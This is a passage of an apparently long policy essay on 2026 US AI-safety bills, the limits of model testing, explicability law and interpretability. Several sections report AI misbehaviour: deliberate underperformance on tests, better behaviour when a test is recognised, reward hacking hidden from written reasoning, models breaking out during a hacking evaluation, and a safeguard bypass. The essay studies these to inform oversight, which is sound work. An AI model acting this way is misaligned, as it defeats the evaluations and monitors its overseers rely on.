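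Industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced its frontier rules with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The new bill added deception to the list of incidents, except when it happens in a test designed to provoke it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, called the act "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached".

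The visibility comes from duties that grow with a company's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose safety incidents. Large developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

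These evaluators would judge whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose evaluators expect a model to bring $200 billion in benefits. A 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million, so the model passes. But if they value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when writing safety rules, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. The model would then fail if they thought the chance of it killing everyone was greater than 1 in 400,000.

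Roman Yampolskiy would presumably fail every powerful model on this standard, while Yann LeCun would pass nearly all of them. The bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, so evaluators might ignore a very small probability, but it sets no threshold. Congress would in effect be asking private firms to settle the dispute over P(doom) separately for each model.

The "stick" is an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An evaluator who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could order the suspension. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing,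 the secretary would have to justify the order. A catastrophic risk means a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses similar numbers but makes a model harder to block. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.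 Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to convince a court of the imminent danger, and would not require evaluators to have a license. Anthropic said the part that would override state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

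In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

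This would put more of the burden on the company than Anthropic's draft does, because the company would have to account for its precautions before anyone had found an imminent danger. The senators had not published a text, so it is impossible to judge how much more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they were still arguing over who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

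Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own framework on October 7. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously, including after release. A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might be the best people to test whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons, and that third parties might be the best to test whether it can deceive its operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework leaves open what would happen to a model that failed, so it could become a test-and-report law or something much stricter.

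### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before deploying an advanced AI system, but it would not create an approval regime. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program and would offer standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

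But the bill only requires developers to take part in testing and reporting, with a heavy penalty for refusing. It doesn't make release depend on the result. The same senators proposed a stricter framework in 2023, available on Sen. Blumenthal's website. It called for an independent body to license the most sophisticated models, with pre-deployment testing as one condition of a license.

The 2025 bill might still lead to strict rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Under the text on congress.wiki, the program would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

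### The bills of December 2026

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had released without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Both earlier House proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these three would.

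Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government had approved it, and independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

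The SAFE AI Act is a bill about evaluating models, but it would also let CAISI restrict their development. CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and stick to them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and his co-authors think it could use that power to ban fully automated AI research.

The federal government has already held back releases without any of these laws. An executive order in June set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. That summer OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "at the request of the US government", in Sam Altman's words. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this de facto government approval. Hashim and his co-authors write that the MONITOR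 Act would formalize what the administration already does.

| Law or bill | Who tests | What counts as failing | Who must prove what | Is release legal by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Breaking its own framework or misreporting | The state must prove a violation | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Not evaluating the model or reducing serious risks | The developer must document its work, and the Commission must justify a restriction | Yes |
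| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy Department | Not taking part | The developer must take part | Yes, for those who take part |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The developer, plus licensed evaluators for the largest | Imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary must justify an order | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage | The government must convince a court | Yes |
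| Senate talks | Undecided | Being judged unsafe | The developer must show reasonable steps if asked | Yes |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties | Not meeting federal standards | Undecided | Undecided |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Missing federal standards or posing unacceptable danger | The developer must meet the standards | Only for models that meet the standards |
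| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Not winning approval | The developer must obtain approval | No |

### What a test can show

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If testers give a model a replica of a company's network and it breaks in, it can break into networks like that one. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Customers with better methods may later find abilities that the testers missed.

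A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by the safety lab Apollo Research, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after it read a document saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. That threat was invented, but a real test of whether a model is too dangerous to release gives the model a similar reason to hide what it can do.

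Safeguards are hard to test for the same reason. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and testers then look for ways around the refusals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was already public, and could get it to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Whatever testing preceded the release had not eliminated this method. The department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the restriction later that month.

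A pass means that the testers found no danger with the methods and time they had, and no practical number of tests can rule out a danger that nobody thought to look for. This matters more for an approval regime than for a power to block. Tests can supply the evidence of danger that a government needs to block a model, but they are much less able to show that a danger is absent or small, which a company seeking approval has to do. The approving authority must therefore either accept something short of proof or approve nothing. Under a power to block, a dangerous model goes on sale if the testers miss the danger.

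### Models used only inside a company

A test before public release also comes too late for some of the worst dangers. In the earlier example, a company's engineers used a model for three months before customers could buy it. During that time, the model could have sabotaged the design of its successor, or a spy could have stolen the model. A test just before public release would not have prevented either.

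The Hugging Face attack happened before any release. OpenAI said that its models broke out during an internal evaluation that prompted them to carry out complex hacks to measure their hacking ability. One of the models was not yet public, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A law requiring tests before release would not have applied yet. A law requiring tests before internal use might not have helped either, because the accident happened during a test. A law to prevent it would have to govern how securely companies test their models, or whether they train such models at all.

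Most laws regulate internal use lightly. The EU's AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for its internal processes. California requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, but the developers decide whether to go ahead. The July FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, so a company would not have to publish a report on a model it kept to itself. The company's safety framework would still have to explain how it decides on internal use, and the secretary's emergency orders could cover that use.

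Of the bills compared here, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require government tests before a developer uses a model internally. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, but give it no power to stop them. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran deals with what happens after testing has failed. It would require developers to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, such as a loss of control. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

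### Too costly, or too weak and too late

Accelerationists object that testing rules favor big companies. A $20 million testing program takes 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Supporters reply that the rules apply only to very large companies. A company with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, and no start-up with $50 million has that many chips.

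This reply holds for the most expensive duties but not for all of them. The Great American AI Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, but the July FRONTIER Act removed that minimum for its lowest tier. The FRONTIER Act also counts the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model. A small firm that downloaded a huge model and made minor changes to it could therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish reports. Congress could fix this by restoring the minimum.

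Another reply is that one federal rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork". The December bills lose much of this advantage because they let states add stricter rules.

Accelerationists also suspect that the leading companies want regulation to shut out competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. But a company can also use its influence to make rules too lenient, and safety advocates accused Anthropic of doing so. Both dangers are greater when companies choose and pay their own testers, because an evaluator who fails a client may lose the next contract. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator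 verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

Officials could also use an approval regime to punish companies they dislike. That is a good reason to be wary of licensing, and an even better reason to be wary of the informal approvals of 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A few weeks later, OpenAI was holding back a model at the government's request. A statute with written standards, deadlines and a right to go to court would probably give companies more protection than they had then.

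Safety groups complain that many of the bills are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The July FRONTIER Act invites a similar criticism, because federal officials could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. The act would also let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but never lower it to keep up with better training methods. Narrow powers can be defended as easier to pass and harder to abuse, but a requirement that danger be imminent is a poor fit for a model that might take years to do harm, or that has learned to behave well while people are watching.

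The other complaint is that the rules would arrive too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and his co-authors call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. To address this, the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while officials use the rest of the 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards.

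Even 18 months may be optimistic. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. The White House is moving faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

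## What an explicability requirement asks for

A test can show that a model does something dangerous without showing why. People who want AI to be explicable want to know why and want someone to be accountable for it. The term "explicability" comes from AI ethics, where the usual examples are decisions about patients, borrowers and job applicants. Some people who fear a catastrophe also want companies to explain their models, but the explanation they need is much harder to give.

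### Where the principle came from

Medical ethicists commonly work with four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) applied these to AI and added explicability as a fifth. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent statements on AI ethics, containing 47 principles in total. All six called for people to be able to understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them, though in different words, such as "transparency" and "intelligibility". Floridi and Cowls combined these demands into one principle that answers two questions: "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

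They argued that the other four principles depend on explicability. For example, nobody can tell whether a hospital's AI system is fair to patients without knowing how it ranks them.

People could agree on explicability even if they disagreed about the risk of extinction. One of the six statements, from the Future of Life Institute, warned about an AI arms race and self-improving AI. The institute later organized the 2023 pause letter. Another statement came from a British House of Lords committee that wanted AI developed for the common good.

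An expert group set up by the European Commission, with Floridi as a member, made explicability one of its four principles in April 2019. The group wanted decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. Where nobody can say why a model produced a particular output, it asked for substitutes, such as records an auditor can check. It also wanted fuller explanations where mistakes do more harm, so a parole decision would need a fuller explanation than a shopping recommendation.

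Accountability, one half of explicability, is possible without the other half, understanding how a system works. Floridi and Cowls thought that accountability requires an adequate understanding of why things went wrong, but in many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A legislature could make AI developers pay for the damage their models do in the same way, whether or not anyone understood the models. That would help a borrower who had lost money, but it would not help after an extinction, because nobody would be alive to claim compensation.

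### Related terms

*Explaining the black box* (2020) observes that law and ethics have no precise definition of explainability, and writers often use it interchangeably with related terms. The terms are more useful if kept distinct. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its training data and test results, so a company can be transparent about a model that nobody understands. Explainability means being able to give understandable reasons for a system's outputs, even if those reasons have to be reconstructed from outside. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, although older papers call a model "interpretable" if it is simple enough for a person to follow unaided. Only explicability includes responsibility, which is missing if a bank explains a refusal perfectly but gives the applicant nobody to appeal to.

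Some systems are hard to understand only because their owners keep them secret. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Disclosure of the method might have helped him in a way that interpretability research would not. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but said judges must receive warnings about the scores' limitations.

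### Four demands

Suppose a bank uses a large AI model to assess mortgage applications, and the model turns Rosa down. A demand for explicability could mean any of these:

1. Disclosure: the developer says how it built and tested the model.
2. Reasons: the bank tells Rosa what counted against her.
3. Internal explanation: someone traces the refusal through the model's computations.
4. Whole-model understanding: someone knows the model's workings well enough to rule out dangerous behavior.

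Disclosure only requires the developer to keep and publish records. Giving Rosa reasons takes more work, but the bank can often do it without looking inside the model. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) pointed out that it is easier to say which factors contributed to one decision than to explain how a complicated algorithm works in general. It cited LIME, a method that works on any model that sorts cases into categories. LIME makes many small changes to Rosa's application, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If lowering her debts changes the answer and altering her age does not, the bank can tell her that her debts were the problem.

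Such reasons are approximate, and a dishonest company can manipulate them. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME generates, so LIME's explanations left race out. An internal explanation could expose this trick, because it would trace the model's computation on Rosa's actual application.

People can also learn from a system's outputs without knowing how it produced them. *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* notes that Go players benefited from knowledge gained through AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, so the players had to find their own, which need not match anything in the program.

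Whole-model understanding is the hardest to achieve because it has to cover situations that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a user can write 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. A safety researcher would have to understand the model's mechanisms well enough to say that none of these inputs could make it, for instance, break into the bank's network.

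### Did Europe outlaw deep learning?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. A few months earlier, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tweeted that from that date the EU would require algorithms to explain their output, "making deep learning illegal" (quoted in Data Science Central). Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, underlies nearly all modern AI. Synced (2018), an AI news site, reported that the tweet started a heated debate and that some critics accused Domingos of misrepresenting the regulation.

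Domingos's conclusion depended on two premises, that the GDPR required an explanation of every output and that deep learning could not supply one. The first was wrong because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions about people that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. They do not cover a program that recognizes cats. Whether the second was right depends on what counts as an explanation. European regulators had already advised companies to find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision. They added that this did not necessarily require a complex explanation of the algorithm, according to ABI Research, a technology consultancy.

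Domingos also argued against requiring explanations at all. A May article in Synced (2018) quotes him as preferring a diagnosis from a 90 percent accurate algorithm that gives no explanation to one from an 80 percent accurate algorithm that does. He asked why the government should make that choice for everyone.

His example compares two algorithms working alone. Out of 1,000 patients, the unexplained algorithm misdiagnoses 100 and the explained one misdiagnoses 200. If a doctor who reads the explanations can catch more than half of those 200 mistakes without overruling any correct diagnoses, the patients do better with the less accurate algorithm. Whether doctors can do that probably depends on the disease. The example also leaves out that people use reasons to decide what to do next. Without them, Rosa cannot tell whether to contest the refusal or pay off a debt and apply again.

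Meanwhile, lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR contained a "right to explanation". The regulation gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Only a recital, an introductory paragraph that is not binding by itself, mentions an explanation of a particular decision. In January 2017 Sandra Wachter, a data ethics researcher at Oxford, and two co-authors argued that the right did not exist. One of them was Floridi, the philosopher who proposed explicability as a principle. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is only "meaningful" if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that this amounts to a right to explanation.

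The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with Selbst and Powles in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but the company could satisfy the law by telling her how different data would have changed the outcome. Wachter had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017 because a company can give them without disclosing the model's inner workings.

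Deep learning remains legal in Europe, and companies there use far larger neural networks than they did in 2018. But a requirement to explain decisions can still keep a technology out of particular uses. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Data Science Central wrote that US regulators had in effect limited lenders and insurers to the simplest statistical models.

### What European law requires now

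The EU's AI Act adds to the GDPR in two ways. First, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and publish a summary of their training data. Second, when an organization relies on a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. This right covers many decisions in which a human has the last word, and the GDPR often leaves those decisions out.

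The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, which is the closest it comes to requiring an explanation of a model's internal workings. A developer can usually comply by explaining what a score means, how accurate it is and when to distrust it. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires anyone to trace an output through a model's computations, let alone understand the whole model.

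| Demand | Question it answers | Does EU law require it? | Can developers do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | How did the developer build and test the system? | Yes, for general-purpose models and high-risk systems | Yes |
| Reasons | Why did I get this decision? | Yes, for some serious decisions | Usually, at least approximately |
| Internal explanation | Which computations produced this output? | No | In part, for some simple outputs |
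| Whole-model understanding | Could this model ever behave dangerously? | No | No |

Much of the support for requiring disclosure and reasons comes from people who care about fairness and due process, the principle that institutions must give people a fair chance to respond to decisions against them. People who want a bank to justify refusing Rosa, or a court to let a defendant examine his risk score, need not have a view on extinction. They can get most of what they want without anyone understanding a neural network's internals.

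People who fear that a model might deceive its developers can't rely on the same duties. A company could truthfully describe how it trained a model, and give good reasons for each of the model's mortgage decisions, but reveal little about what the model might do with control of a computer network. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to learn that.

### What interpretability can do

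Looking inside a model is difficult because its rules, unlike those of ordinary software, are not written by hand. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose the training data and the general design, and training then adjusts billions of numbers. Those numbers encode the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, along with whatever might make it dangerous, but nothing marks which numbers encode what.

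Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. In models that process images, they found some that responded to cars or wheels. But in language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas, because training packs more concepts into a network than it has neurons. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can partly separate these concepts by finding combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for music that expresses discontent.

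Researchers can check what a feature does by changing its strength. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the feature affects what the model writes.

Features combine into circuits, which show some of the steps between a question and an answer. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to produce "Austin". This explains an output in terms of the model's internals, but the output is very simple. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which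 30 million would be about 3 percent.

Interpretability has nevertheless become useful for testing. In an experiment that Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Later in 2025, Anthropic used such tools when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model sometimes behaved worse. This suggests that it behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them, which would have been hard to discover with ordinary testing.

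Research from 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used probes, which are simple programs that learn to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. akulakov reports in *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* that a signal associated with desperation rose before the model began to cheat on a task and fell once the cheating had succeeded. The newsletter likens this to emotional coping, which goes further than the evidence. The probe shows that some internal activity resembles the activity that accompanies text about desperation, but it cannot show that the model feels anything. A developer could still use the signal as an alarm without knowing what causes it.

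None of these results comes close to an understanding of a whole model. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic has the more modest goal for 2027 of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems".

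Tools that detect most of a model's problems would greatly improve testing, but they could not guarantee that the model won't cause a catastrophe. Suppose a scan has a 95 percent chance of finding any given flaw, and a model has ten flaws, each of which the scan finds or misses independently. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that the model would go into use with at least one undetected flaw.

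Amodei therefore opposed making interpretability compulsory, at least for now. He wrote that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. AFP lists him among the doomers, but the disclosure he proposed is the easiest of the four demands to meet.

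### Why a model's written reasoning is not enough

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. An automated monitor that reads this reasoning can catch far more cheating than one that sees only the model's actions. But the reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the answer, so reading it may not replace studying the model's internals.

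In a harmless example from 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its training data contained many descriptions of that method and presumably none of the one it had used.

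Google found a more worrying gap in an experiment on reward hacking that it reported in October 2026. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might delete the test that the program fails. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

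Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, but terms related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

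If the 26 percent increase is in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. The drop of 61 percent therefore seems to come much more from the model discussing its shortcuts less than from it openly taking fewer.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. Talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and was not part of any released Google model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

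The result suggests that an explicability law could backfire if it punished companies whenever a model's reasoning looked alarming. Companies would have a motive to train the alarming passages away, and regulators might then see less of the behavior they most needed to know about. A better rule would require companies to disclose whether they had trained a model on its written reasoning, so that readers would know how far to trust that reasoning.

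Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every model current in October 2026 on a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. The score would give an auditor less reason to take the model's reasoning at face value, though it does not show that the model conceals anything.

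Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model run its internal computations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. In *Red Alert* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. He added that, by OpenAI's own account, better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If more of a model's reasoning takes place in numbers that nobody can read, developers will depend more on interpretability to explain what it does.

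## When a requirement amounts to a ban

Nobody can fully explain a frontier model, so a law that let companies release only models they could fully explain would stop them from releasing any frontier model. It would be a de facto ban, meaning a requirement that no developer it covers can meet. This would be true even if the law prohibited nothing explicitly and its sponsors called it a transparency rule. Opponents of regulation also call much milder rules bans, including some that companies could easily follow, so it helps to have a way to tell when they are right.

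### Permits and exemptions

German administrative lawyers have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. They distinguish two sorts of law that forbid an activity unless an authority allows it. Under a "preventive" prohibition, the legislature has nothing against the activity but wants an official to check it first. Building a house is the usual example. A builder whose plans meet the rules has a right to the permit and can sue if the authority refuses. Under a "repressive" prohibition, the legislature thinks the activity is harmful in itself and wants to stop it, with rare exceptions. Someone who wants to build in a nature reserve can ask for an exemption, but the authority can generally refuse even if the plans meet every building rule.

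Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, a study of environmental permits, traces the doctrine to the jurists Otto Mayer and Richard Thoma. Lawyers have mainly used two criteria to tell the types apart: whether the applicant has a right to permission, and whether the activity is socially harmful. Schreiber doubts both. An authority that must grant a permit when vague conditions are met can have nearly as much freedom as one that may choose whether to grant an exemption, and people in a diverse society disagree about which activities are harmful.

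Disagreement about harm is a particular problem for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence is about the most harmful thing anyone could do, while Marc Andreessen thinks the harm comes from slowing AI down. If lawyers had to decide whether AI development was harmful before they could classify a law restricting it, they would have to settle the dispute over P(doom).

Schreiber keeps two types of prohibition but separates them by how the legislature and the administration share responsibility. In one, officials check whether an applicant meets the law's conditions, while in the other they have a mandate to shape the outcome themselves. Bernie Sanders's data center bill shows how hard it can be to predict which type a law will produce. The moratorium would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products. Under the U.S. Senate text, that approval is meant to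 ensure that products are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". An agency could turn this into a list of tests that a careful company would pass, or it could demand proof that a product poses no threat to humanity's future, which no company could supply.

A law can also forbid something on paper and stop hardly anyone. Since January 2026, German men aged 17 and over have needed the armed forces' permission to spend more than three months abroad. The armed forces must grant it for any period in which a man is not due for call-up, and because military service is currently voluntary, arguably nobody is due. The defense ministry has since issued a general order exempting the men affected. *Verfassungsrechtliche Fragen zur Genehmigungspflicht für Auslandsaufenthalte nach § 3 Abs. 2 Wehrpflichtgesetz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages,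 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, points out that a duty to notify the authorities would be milder, because a traveler would not have to apply formally or wait for a decision, and officials could not refuse. An AI company that only has to report a new model has the same advantages over one that needs approval.

### Three questions

These cases suggest a test that doesn't depend on what a law is called or on whether AI is dangerous:

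1. Does the rule forbid an activity until someone clears it or the developer meets a condition?
2. Can any developer meet the condition, now or in the foreseeable future?
3. Does the rule stop companies from building a system, or only from releasing it?

A rule that allows the activity before its condition is met is not a ban, though it may still be expensive. If the rule forbids the activity until then, and some developers can meet the condition, it works like a building permit. If no developer can meet the condition, the rule is a ban until one can. What the ban covers depends on whether the rule applies to building, releasing, or both.

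Developers cannot meet some conditions themselves. The data center moratorium would end only when Congress passed certain laws, so even a company with a perfect safety record could only lobby. Other conditions are difficult, but companies can work toward meeting them. A standard that took two years of research to reach would stop companies for about two years and give them a strong reason to do the research quickly.

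The word "foreseeable" is there because legislators sometimes set standards that nobody can yet meet. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut certain exhaust pollutants by 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Carmakers protested that they lacked the technology, and the government pushed back the deadlines. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and carmakers eventually met the main targets. They could keep selling cars in the meantime because Congress had given them several years' notice. If the standard had applied immediately, it would have stopped car sales until the converters were ready.

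Whether a rule forbids building a model or only releasing it matters to both sides. A rule against release allows internal use, but it can still slow development because companies pay for training partly out of what they earn from customers. A rule against building prevents internal use too, but then researchers can't study the finished model to find out whether the fear was justified.

### How many tests would be enough?

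Whether a developer can meet a safety standard depends on how much safety the standard requires and what evidence officials accept. If officials accept only test results, statistics limits how much safety any developer can show.

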